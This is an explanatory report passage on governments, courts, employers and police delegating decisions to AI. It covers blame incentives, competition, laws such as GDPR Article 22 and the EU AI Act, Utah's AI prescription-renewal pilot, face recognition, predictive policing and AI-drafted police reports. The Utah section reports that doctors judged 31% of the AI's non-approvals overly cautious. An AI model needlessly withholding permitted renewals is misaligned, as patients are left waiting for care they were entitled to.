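### Why agreeing with the machine is safer for an official

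The political scientist Christopher Hood argued in *The Blame Game* (2011) that politicians and officials expect more blame for a failure than credit for an equal success, and organise their work accordingly. They can limit blame by replacing personal discretion with a fixed procedure. An official who followed the procedure can point to it when something goes wrong. Following an AI system's output is such a procedure, and an official who overrides it has to defend that decision as her own.

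Suppose an official thinks there is a probability *p* that the machine is wrong about a case. She receives one unit of blame if she follows it and it is wrong, and *r* units if she overrides it and it was right. By the same arithmetic as for the bail threshold, she minimises expected blame by overriding only when *p* is above *r*/(1 + *r*). If a mistaken override brings three times as much blame, she needs to be more than 75% sure that the machine is wrong. When she is 60% sure, she signs a decision that she thinks is probably mistaken. Better training wouldn't change this, because she isn't being careless.

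Alex Albright found evidence of this effect among bail judges in Kentucky. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, she compared cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with similar cases in which they didn't. A lenient recommendation made judges more likely to be lenient, and Albright argues that it protected them from blame if the defendant went on to commit a crime. The effect can therefore help defendants whom a nervous judge would otherwise have jailed.

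Politicians can also shift blame to an algorithm. When the pandemic stopped school exams in England in 2020, the exam regulator used a statistical model to set grades, and it lowered nearly 40% of teachers' assessments. After protests, the government abandoned those grades. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm", although people had chosen it and approved its use. Blaming the algorithm did not protect everyone, however, as the head of the regulator resigned and the education department's top official lost his job.

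An employer can make overriding safer by requiring the official to explain her decision whether she follows the machine or overrides it. This moves *r* closer to one and lowers the threshold towards 50%, but it takes time that an office with a backlog doesn't have.

### How competition can defeat restraint

Suppose two agencies each have a budget of £3 million, and the finance ministry moves £2 million from the slower agency to the faster one. An agency that delegates its decisions to AI becomes faster but loses £1 million through errors and declining staff skills. If both delegate, they are equally fast and no money moves. The table shows what each has left, in millions of pounds.

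| | Agency B keeps human decisions | Agency B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency A keeps human decisions** | A has 3, B has 3 | A has 1, B has 4 |
| **Agency A delegates** | A has 4, B has 1 | A has 2, B has 2 |

A does better by delegating whatever B does. If B keeps its decisions with humans, A gets £4 million by delegating instead of £3 million, and if B delegates, A gets £2 million by delegating instead of £1 million. B faces the same choice, so both delegate and get £2 million each, although they would have had £3 million each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

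The result depends on several assumptions. If the ministry moved only £500,000, delegation would cost more than it gained and neither agency would delegate. If AI made fewer errors than officials and did no lasting harm to their skills, both agencies would be better off delegating and there would be no dilemma. A minister could also bind both agencies with one rule, which is easier within a government than between countries.

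The agencies may also keep decisions with humans if they face this choice every year. Suppose each promises to do so until the other delegates, and to delegate forever after that. An agency that breaks the promise gains £1 million this year but loses £1 million in every later year. Keeping the promise is then worthwhile if each agency values next year's money at least half as much as this year's. But each must be able to see whether the other has delegated, and it may not notice when the other's officials gradually stop checking the AI's work.

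The table also assumes that the agencies' errors harm the agencies themselves. If the harm falls on wrongly refused applicants instead, an agency loses nothing by delegating and has no reason to want joint restraint. An agreement between agencies wouldn't protect the applicants, who would need enforceable rights or compensation.

Competition already influences what ministers say about the courts. The courts minister, Sarah Sackman, said in September 2026 that there was "no choice but to embrace" the opportunities of AI, according to *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister* (Rose, 2026). She worried that English law would lose business to other countries' law and that the courts would fall behind the big London law firms. The pressure is stronger in war. Asia Times reports that Maven, the US military's AI targeting system, raised target output from fewer than 100 a day to more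 than 5,000 during the 2026 Iran war, or one every 17 seconds. A commander who slows down to check each target may fear that the enemy will not do the same.

### Suppliers and opponents

Companies that sell AI have an interest in delegation, and they can encourage it through low prices as well as lobbying. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for $1 for a year, and Google soon offered its own for less than 50 cents. At those prices an agency can start without a serious debate about cost. By the time the price rises, its staff may rely on the product, and contract terms may also make it difficult to leave. Lammy announced his plans for the courts at a Microsoft event and praised his ministry's heavy use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. This shows how close suppliers are to ministers, but it doesn't show that Microsoft influenced the plan.

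Unions have pushed against delegation. In 2025 California unions backed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. It would have applied, for example, to suspensions on a building site based on camera alerts alone. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Professional bodies have similar concerns and often more influence over procedure. The Law Society has reservations about the accuracy of AI interpreters in court, though its members also have work to lose. Courts can set limits themselves. The Civil Justice Council wants witnesses to declare that AI has not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, and the Supreme Court's president, Lord Reed, has warned that AI-made decisions could undermine public trust, according to Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of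 lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026).

The retreat over jury trials suggests that opposition can defeat proposals even when there is pressure to reduce a backlog. Norris said he had changed course because of the strength of feeling about the proposals, which his predecessor had called desperately needed. But juries are old and familiar, and everyone would have noticed their absence, whereas it is much harder to rally opposition to a new summary tool.

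### What the public accepts

Public opinion depends heavily on what AI would be used for. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 Americans in June 2025, about 70% accepted at least a small role for AI in finding fraud in benefit claims, but around 60% wanted it to have no role in decisions about how to govern the country. Asia Times cites another American study from 2025 that found mixed support for government use of AI, and less support for using it in high-stakes decisions.

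The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed more than 3,500 people in Britain for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), and 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. This suggests that many people's acceptance is conditional, and a government that automates first and adds safeguards later could lose it.

In a 2021 survey by Spain's IE University, 51% of Europeans favoured replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm, though British respondents were strongly against it. The survey asked about an imaginary algorithm with no supplier, errors or maintenance agency, so people may have been expressing distrust of their politicians more than support for an algorithm.

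Surveys also measure opinions of AI in general, while officials usually introduce it one tool at a time. Someone who opposes machine judges may not object to automatic transcripts, or later to summaries of those transcripts. She could accept each new tool without anyone asking her how much of the judge's work a machine should do.

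## How law gives machine decisions force, and where it stops them

Software has no legal powers of its own, so its output can bind people only if the law attributes it to someone who does, such as a minister, a doctor or an employer. Some laws treat a decision as the official's even if a computer produced it. Others depend on who actually made the decision, and restrict it or deny it legal force if no person did.

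### Australian statutes that lend the computer a name

Under section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the head of the social security department can arrange for a computer program to make decisions that she could make herself. The law then treats the program's decision as hers. Section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 does the same for the immigration minister. Lawyers call this "deeming", which means treating something as true whether or not it is.

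Suppose a program rejects a pension claim. The law deems the department head to have rejected it, although she knew nothing about the claim. This gives the department a valid decision, and the claimant can appeal it just as if an official had read the file.

Deeming doesn't make a decision good. It works best for conditions that a program can check, such as whether a claimant is over 67. Many statutes instead require an official to do what is "fair and reasonable", and Australia's Administrative Review Council advised in 2004 that computers should generally not make decisions that involve such discretion. Section 6A doesn't contain that limit, so the department has to decide which cases are simple enough for a computer.

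### The letter that was not a decision

Without a deeming statute, a court may have to work out whether anyone made a decision. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,788, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer typed details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter offered to accept A$839,115 by 30 January 2015 and described that sum as including interest. The officer hadn't read the letter and hadn't meant it to mention interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed most of the interest.

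In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed with Pintarich that the letter offered to settle the whole debt, but he lost two to one. The majority held that a decision to cancel interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much, and was still considering the request. Since he had reached no conclusion, the letter was not a decision, and the tax office could later decide otherwise.

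Justice Kerr dissented, objecting that officials could now disown a letter by pointing out that it didn't match what they had been thinking. He compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter, gets back the wrong text and signs it without checking. Kerr would have asked whether the letter came out of the agency's normal work and whether the outside world would see it as a decision. A tax office's letter about tax would pass that test, but a tax demand from a dog catcher would not. He also pointed out that the bank had apparently relied on the letter when it lent money. Kerr doubted the majority's view that such cases would be rare, because he expected more and more decisions to mix human and automated work. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

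The majority's test protected the office that had failed to check its own letter, even though requiring a real decision-maker seems like a safeguard against rubber-stamping. The evidence about the officer's state of mind came from the officer. The same reasoning might let someone who receives a bill that no official considered argue that nobody had decided to charge her, but it might also leave her without a decision to challenge in court. In *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, Huggins (2018) uses the case to ask whether traditional doctrines still suit automated government.

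### Utah's promise not to enforce its rules

Utah gave force to prescription renewals by an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, by agreeing not to enforce the rules against them. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that state and federal law don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. A 2024 Utah law lets a state office suspend enforcement of particular rules for companies that want to test AI products.

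The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, allows Doctronic's AI to authorise a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's prescription. The state's licensing division won't act against the company for these renewals while it keeps to the agreement. The promise also covers clinicians whose only part in a renewal is to be "the named prescriber". A prescription can therefore carry the name of a doctor who has never dealt with the patient.

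Under the waiver, patients who are harmed can still sue. Utah also can't waive federal law, although the Associated Press reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

The agreement lists 192 drugs or drug combinations, including vitamin E, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. The patient proves her identity and photographs the bottle or its label, and the system compares the photo with a prescription database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If the answers raise a concern, the case goes to a doctor.

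Human checks are meant to shrink in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and doctors review all of them afterwards. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. The system would move from stage 2, where it recommends, to stage 3, where it decides unless a human stops it, when the second phase starts. That human would be the pharmacist, who can refer any renewal to a doctor.

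### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of them found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. At these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals per 1,000 requests. The first doctor would want more information on about 65 of them, and for about 22, neither doctor would find renewal appropriate.

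The 97% figure is weaker than it looks because only disputed cases got a second opinion, which could raise the figure but never lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review. The AI did not approve the renewal in the other 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would spare some patients a delay but could also let through more renewals that a doctor would have questioned.

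About three months in, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, and the office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They said they had learned about the pilot only after it started. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) and kept the pilot running, though it later set up a working group with the board. The state also dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

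Doctors were still approving every renewal in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The original agreement ran for 12 months from 24 October 2025 and could be extended once, for up to a year. It isn't clear whether the state has extended it.

Utah has meanwhile gone further with other companies, announcing a pilot on 5 October 2026 in which an app from Nolla Health writes first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that Nolla can move to lighter review only if doctors agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions and it never misses a patient who should not have the drug. Doctronic's proposal lists the measures it will report but sets no pass marks. Its AI would fall short of 95% if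 only the first doctor's opinion counted, but would pass if the second doctor's approvals were included, so the definition of agreement matters as much as the number.

Utah let an AI start treatments before the AI that renews them had completed its first phase, although acne creams are less dangerous than blood thinners and Nolla met with the licensing board beforehand.

### When a credit score is the decision

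Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect her in a similarly significant way, as the refusal of a loan does. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with her, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, she can give her side, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

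European data protection authorities have tried to stop companies from getting around the word "solely" by paying a clerk to click "approve". Under their guidance, a token gesture doesn't count as human review, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The problem is harder when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan because of a low score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. According to the German court that heard the case, a low score almost always led lenders to refuse a loan.

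In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, the court reasoned, Article 22 would not have protected the applicant against SCHUFA, which calculated the score and knew how it worked, and the lender would have owed her an explanation it couldn't give.

The ruling could reach other suppliers, such as a company that sells fraud scores to a welfare office. The court didn't specify how heavily the buyer must rely on a score. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 low scorers, the score surely determines the decision, but this is much less certain if the bank checks their payslips and refuses 60. A supplier's legal position may therefore depend on how its customers use its scores, which it has limited control over.

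### Britain permits what the EU restricts

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with looser rules. Organisations can now make significant automated decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

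The British definition of an automated decision still depends on whether a person had real authority over it. A decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and in judging this an organisation must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

The main difference is that a German bank needs one of the GDPR's exceptions to automate loan refusals at stage 4, where people can only appeal afterwards. A British bank usually does not need one. The British safeguards therefore mainly help people who contest decisions. If 1,000 applicants are wrongly refused and 50 complain, human review can correct at most 50 refusals unless the bank uses what it learns to reopen the other cases.

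### A duty to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Under Article 14, developers must build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, scoring credit and assessing benefit claims. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

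These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Until then, people affected by these systems have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

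Article 14 makes it possible for a person to overrule the machine, but it can't ensure that she does. A developer could supply a clear explanation and a working override button that nobody presses. Research on human review is needed to determine whether people use such controls.

### Dismissals in California

Most American employers can dismiss a worker for almost any lawful reason, so it rarely matters legally whether a manager or a program made the decision. California's 2026 legislation addresses dismissals by AI alone, after Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2025. A rule against relying on AI alone has the same weakness as the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR, because an employer may try to satisfy it by having a manager click to approve the program's decision.

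California's privacy regulations define human involvement more strictly. From January 2027, the businesses they cover must meet new duties when they use automated technology for decisions such as dismissals, unless a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Suppose a construction manager signs a scaffolder's dismissal letter because software has logged three missing-helmet alerts. If he never opens the video, he fails the requirement to analyse the evidence.

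### Whether American agencies may delegate to algorithms

Under the US Constitution, only Congress can make federal laws, and the "nondelegation doctrine" limits how much of that power it can give away. Since 1928, the Supreme Court has let Congress pass rule-making authority to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The test is lenient, and the Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine only in 1935. Courts are more suspicious of regulatory power given to private parties, who may use it for their own benefit.

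Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that many agency uses of machine learning to write rules or decide cases would not unlawfully hand off power that Congress meant officials to exercise. A machine learning model needs a goal in mathematical form, so officials have to define what they want more precisely than most statutes do. An algorithm also has no selfish interests, so a main reason for distrusting private parties with government power does not apply to it. And if officials choose the goal and control how the agency uses the results, the model is closer to a measuring instrument than to an independent decision-maker.

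Suppose a safety agency can inspect 1,000 of 50,000 building sites. Officials might tell a model to find the sites where inspections would prevent the most serious injuries. That goal is an intelligible principle that a court could compare with the statute. If they asked for the sites with the most violations, the model might pick sites where most violations are missing paperwork. The precision that Coglianese and Lehr value lets others see which goal officials chose, but only if the agency publishes the goal.

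Their argument is less convincing for language models, which became widespread after they wrote. An agency that asks a chatbot to draft a pipeline safety rule hasn't given it a mathematical goal, and the supplier has already set many of the model's priorities. Officials can still lawfully adopt the draft if they read it carefully enough to understand it and make it their own.

A delegation can be constitutional and still be unwise. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, uses administrative law to suggest what people should delegate to AI systems that govern other AI systems. Congress faces a similar problem when it depends on agencies that know more than it does and may drift from the purpose it gave them.

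Caputo would limit each delegation to a specific purpose and give the AI clear guidance. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect Congress to be explicit when it delegates decisions of great importance. By analogy, he suggests that humans might keep decisions such as whether to use autonomous AI in the military, or at least closely instruct and supervise the AI. On more technical matters, an AI could, for example, research and propose a threshold for safety testing, which an accountable person could accept or reject.

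Caputo also borrows procedures that help judges supervise experts. A judge who doesn't understand the chemistry behind a pollution limit can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave reasons. Those must be the agency's actual reasons for the decision, not ones it thought of later. He would also require AI systems to take public comments into account, as agencies must.

These procedures work partly because they require effort from an agency. A language model could answer 10,000 public comments in an afternoon without any of them affecting the result, and the reasons it writes may not be what produced its answer. Caputo hopes that tools for examining a model's internal workings could eventually reveal its reasons better than anyone can reveal a human official's, though current methods fall well short of that. He calls his analysis preliminary and acknowledges that administrative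 law fits some of these problems badly.

### Who signs and who really decides

Suppose software drafts refusals of a welfare benefit and an officer signs each one after six seconds. The table shows how much her signature would matter if each rule applied to her or to someone in a similar position.

| Rule | What matters | Effect of a six-second signature |
|---|---|---|
| Australian deeming statutes | Whose decision the law says it is | None is needed, because the refusal counts as the department head's anyway |
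| *Pintarich* | Whether an official reached a conclusion | Probably enough, if she meant to refuse the claims |
| Utah's waiver | A doctor's approval at first, then mainly a doctor's name | A doctor's quick approval would do in the first phase; later phases don't require one beforehand |
| GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling | Who really decides | Probably a token gesture, so the refusal needs an exception |
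| UK Act of 2025 | Who really decides | Probably not meaningful, but the refusal is usually lawful with safeguards |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Whether a person can overrule the system | The system may comply if its design would let her overrule it |
| California's privacy regulations | Whether a person analysed the output and could change the result | A manager who dismissed someone this way would probably fail |
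| US nondelegation doctrine | Who set the goal and kept control | Little, if officials set the goal and supervise the system |

Rules that depend on a name are easy to apply and easy for outsiders to rely on. A pharmacist can see at once whether a prescription carries a prescriber's name, and Pintarich's bank could read the letterhead. But these rules let real authority move to a machine without any change in the law or the paperwork.

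Rules that depend on whether reviewers have real authority protect people better but are harder to enforce. The organisation holds the records that would show how long its staff spent on each file, while the person it refused usually has only a letter. Reviewers may also exercise that authority at first, then get used to signing without reading. Vos thinks that replacing human judges without the parties' consent would require legislation, but similarly finds it hard to distinguish machine-made judgments from machine-assisted ones, because AI can produce advice much faster than a judge can check it.

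A legislature could combine the two approaches by naming a responsible official and requiring that official's office to record how long reviewers spend on each case and what evidence they open. A claimant would then know whom to challenge and could use the records to prove that nobody had considered her case.

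## Policing: robots, alerts, reports and automatic fines

A police officer can stop, search, arrest or fine someone, and in rare cases may lawfully kill. Police forces now use machines to do physically dangerous work, pick out suspects, write incident reports and issue fines. The robots used for dangerous work have gained no authority, but traffic cameras have come close to being used to punish people without human involvement.

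### Bomb robots in Dallas and San Francisco

A bomb disposal robot is a small vehicle with a camera and an arm, which an officer drives by remote control. If the bomb goes off, it destroys the robot instead of killing an officer. The US Department of Defense gave police forces 479 of these robots between 2006 and 2014, according to *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (James, 2016).

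On 7 July 2016 a gunman, Micah Johnson, killed five police officers in Dallas and wounded seven. Officers cornered him in a building, and hours of gunfire and failed negotiation followed. The police chief, David Brown, told his tactical team to find a way to stop Johnson without putting more officers in danger. The team loaded a robot with a pound of C-4 explosive, drove it to the other side of a wall from him and set off the charge, killing him. It was reportedly the first time American police had used a robot to kill a suspect. A grand jury declined to charge the officers, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*.

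People made every decision in Dallas. Brown asked for a plan, and his officers chose the explosive and controlled the robot and the detonation. The robot therefore doesn't fit any of the five stages of delegation. A parking camera that issues fines has more authority than the robot had. One expert James quotes saw no fundamental ethical difference between the robot and a sniper's rifle.

Critics worry more about how distance affects the people using force. Officers under fire may have to shoot at once, but officers operating a robot from a distance can often wait. If they can kill a suspect without risk to themselves, they may try less hard to end a standoff peacefully. Unlike an officer, a robot also can't refuse an order. Other experts thought the circumstances in Dallas were so unusual that police would rarely use the tactic again.

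California requires elected local officials to approve police policies on military-style equipment. Under that rule, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 on 29 November 2022 for a policy that let police use robots for potentially lethal force in extreme circumstances. Police chief William Scott called this "a last resort option" in the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022).

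Protesters gathered outside City Hall, and critics warned about militarising and automating policing (Associated Press, *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots patrol*, 2022). A week after the first vote, the board unanimously banned lethal robots "for now" and sent the issue back to a committee (Associated Press, *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now*, 2022). The board does not appear to have revived the policy. This delegation was easy to reverse because opponents could read the policy and lobby the people who had voted for it, and the police did not yet depend on it.

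### Drones that arrive before the officers

In 2018 police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls. A pilot at a control centre flies the drone from a rooftop to the address, and it streams video to the officers on their way. About 1,500 American police agencies had drones by 2024, though most did not send them ahead of officers. In 2025 federal regulators made such programmes easier to start by making it much quicker for police to get permission to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight.

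A caller in Chula Vista reported a man waving a gun outside a taco shop. A police drone pilot saw the man light a cigarette with the supposed gun and told the officers before they arrived. Officers who expect a gun are more likely to shoot, so the information may have prevented a death. The department has flown more than 20,000 drone missions and, by its own count, avoided sending a patrol car in roughly a fifth to a quarter of them.

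These figures are weak evidence of better policing. Pilots choose the calls where a drone seems useful, and arriving sooner doesn't necessarily prevent an injury or solve a crime. Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial. The magazine WIRED analysed nearly 10,000 Chula Vista flights in 2024 and found that about one in ten had no stated purpose and no link to an emergency call. It also found that people in poorer neighbourhoods had more drones overhead.

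A police drone is at stage 1 because a person decides what matters in its video. Patrol robots in Singapore and autonomous security vehicles in Miami go a little further. They can recognise faces or vehicles and alert police, according to Asia Times, so software selects whom officers look at.

### How face recognition produces a suspect

Face recognition software converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to those of other faces. If the similarity passes a threshold, the software reports a possible match. Police use it to search a database for matches to a photograph of an unknown person. They also use it live, comparing everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist of wanted people.

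False alerts can be an even bigger problem when police cameras look for wanted people than when cameras check for helmets on building sites, because wanted people are much rarer than workers without helmets. Suppose a camera scans 100,000 people, of whom 20 are on the watchlist. If it recognises 90% of those 20, it raises 18 correct alerts. If it also wrongly matches one in 1,000 of the others, it raises about 100 false ones. About 85% of its alerts are then wrong, even though it correctly ignored 99.9% of the people who weren't on the watchlist.

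London's Metropolitan Police has had much better results. In the year to September 2025, its live cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces and produced 2,077 alerts, of which the force counted ten as false. That is about one false alert per 310,000 faces scanned, or one per 200 alerts. The alerts led to 962 arrests. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, which is worrying, but ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate. The figures don't show how many wanted people walked past unrecognised. In January 2026 the British government said it would increase the number of camera vans from ten to 50.

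A face recognition alert doesn't by itself justify an arrest. In Britain, an officer compares the matched pictures and can ask the person who they are, but needs reasonable grounds for suspicion or a warrant to arrest them. American police need "probable cause", and many forces' rules treat a match as only a lead. On paper, face recognition is at stage 1.

American police have sometimes chosen whom to arrest based on a facial recognition match. Detroit police had a blurry picture of a man stealing watches, and a search returned an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams. Police put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked him. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

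The line-up could not independently confirm the match, because the software had already picked Williams for his resemblance to the thief. Suppose police search ten million photos with software that wrongly matches one stranger in a million. They will get about ten lookalikes, even if the thief isn't in the database. A witness shown one of them beside five people who look less like the thief will naturally choose the lookalike. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people on a match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

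A Washington Post investigation in January 2025 found at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition matches. It also found that 15 police departments had arrested people on the basis of a match, without other evidence linking them to the crime. Basic checks would have cleared most of the eight. For example, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, though nobody had described a pregnant attacker.

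Police reply that the software finds suspects in cases that would otherwise go unsolved, and that human witnesses are unreliable too. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to more than half of the American convictions that DNA tests have overturned. Eight known errors are few compared with the number of searches, but nobody counts wrongful arrests systematically, and someone who pleads guilty may never learn that software picked her out.

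The choice of threshold can matter as much as the software, and an officer who receives a match has no say in that choice. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that British police leaders had raised the threshold for searches of a national database after tests showed bias against women and Black people. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The leaders reversed the change after forces complained about losing leads.

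Simpler alerts can also cause harm when officers don't check them. Asia Times reports that in Colorado in 2020, police held a mother and her children at gunpoint after a number plate reader flagged their car as stolen. The stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from another state with the same plate number, so checking the full record would have cleared the family.

### Why some cities dropped predictive policing

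Predictive policing software estimates where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. PredPol, one of the best-known products, used the time, place and type of past crimes to mark small squares on a map for extra patrols. Chicago instead gave people a score for their risk of being involved in a shooting, as attacker or victim.

An officer can lawfully drive through a square marked by a crime prediction but can't search everyone in it. To stop someone briefly, American police need reasonable suspicion about that person. But the Supreme Court allows presence in a "high-crime area" to count as one factor, so a prediction could help justify a stop that the officer couldn't otherwise defend.

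The best evidence in favour comes from a randomised trial in Los Angeles. Mohler and colleagues (2015) found that the software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a human analyst, and that patrols using it reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. Several of the researchers had a financial interest in PredPol. The news organisation The Markup later checked 23,631 of the company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 0.5% matched a reported crime. Plainfield's police said they had hardly used the predictions, so the low match rate is probably not due to patrols deterring the predicted crimes.

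Cities gave different reasons for stopping. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing pandemic budget cuts, a year after the city's police inspector general could not determine whether it worked. Chicago abandoned its list around the same time. RAND Corporation researchers had found that an early version did not reduce violence, but that people on the list were more likely to be arrested for shootings, perhaps because police treated it as a list of suspects. Santa Cruz, an early PredPol customer, banned predictive policing in June 2020 over concerns about racial bias.

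Police records can create racial bias even if the software never uses race. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug dealing, but police send 70% of patrols to one of them. About 70% of the offences they record will be in that neighbourhood, and software that learns from those records will recommend sending most patrols there again.

The EU has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Britain has continued to experiment with crime prediction. According to Asia Times, its government admitted in 2025 to developing a "homicide prediction project" that flags people considered capable of murder.

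### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Writing reports takes time that officers could spend on patrol. An Oklahoma City police sergeant would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing up how he and his dog had searched for suspects, but in 2024 he let software write the first draft (Associated Press, 2024). The software, Draft One, is made by the body-camera company Axon. It transcribes the camera's audio, and the officer enters details such as the type of crime and whether anyone was arrested. A language model then writes a narrative, which the officer edits and signs, so Draft One is at stage 2.

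Police in Anchorage, Alaska, had a free 90-day trial of an AI tool that drafts police reports and decided in late 2024 not to continue. The deputy chief, Gina Burington, said that checking the drafts used up the time saved on writing, but gave no figures for writing time (Early, 2024, *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports*). Officers also had to add anything they had seen but not said aloud.

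A randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, measured whether the report-writing software Draft One saves officers time. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, assigned 42 officers to use the software and 43 to write as usual, then timed 755 reports. Officers with the software took about 30 minutes less on average, but a few very long reports made that estimate too imprecise to be of much use, with a 95% confidence interval from about 107 minutes faster to 48 minutes slower. Without the longest 5% of reports, officers using the software were three minutes slower, with an interval from four minutes faster to ten minutes slower.

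A small saving is still possible, but the trial doesn't support the 82% reduction in writing time that Axon advertised in a quote from an officer. Part of the difference may come from what each figure measures. The trial timed whole reports, including the data on every witness and piece of property, which officers have to enter themselves even with Draft One. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, reported an average of eight minutes with the software and 23 without it, according to KQED. But the comparison wasn't randomised, so officers might have used the software for simpler incidents.

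Better reports could justify the software even if it saved no time. In a later study, 92 senior officers assessed 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with AI, without being told which was which. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th to the 36th percentile, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group. That result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.038), and the researchers tested several qualities at once, so it could be due to chance. There was no reliable difference in overall quality, and the officers approved both kinds of report at the same rate.

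Some individual errors are serious. When Australian police tested Draft One on an old case, it wrote that a man with a hidden firearm had threatened a woman's life, though she had told officers there were no threats (Fradella and White, 2026, *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time*). Hertfordshire police in England tried a different tool, which turns video interviews with domestic abuse victims into witness statements. The first version invented some content, and its statements were harder to read than officers' own, according to The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI*.

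### Prosecutors' objections and California's law

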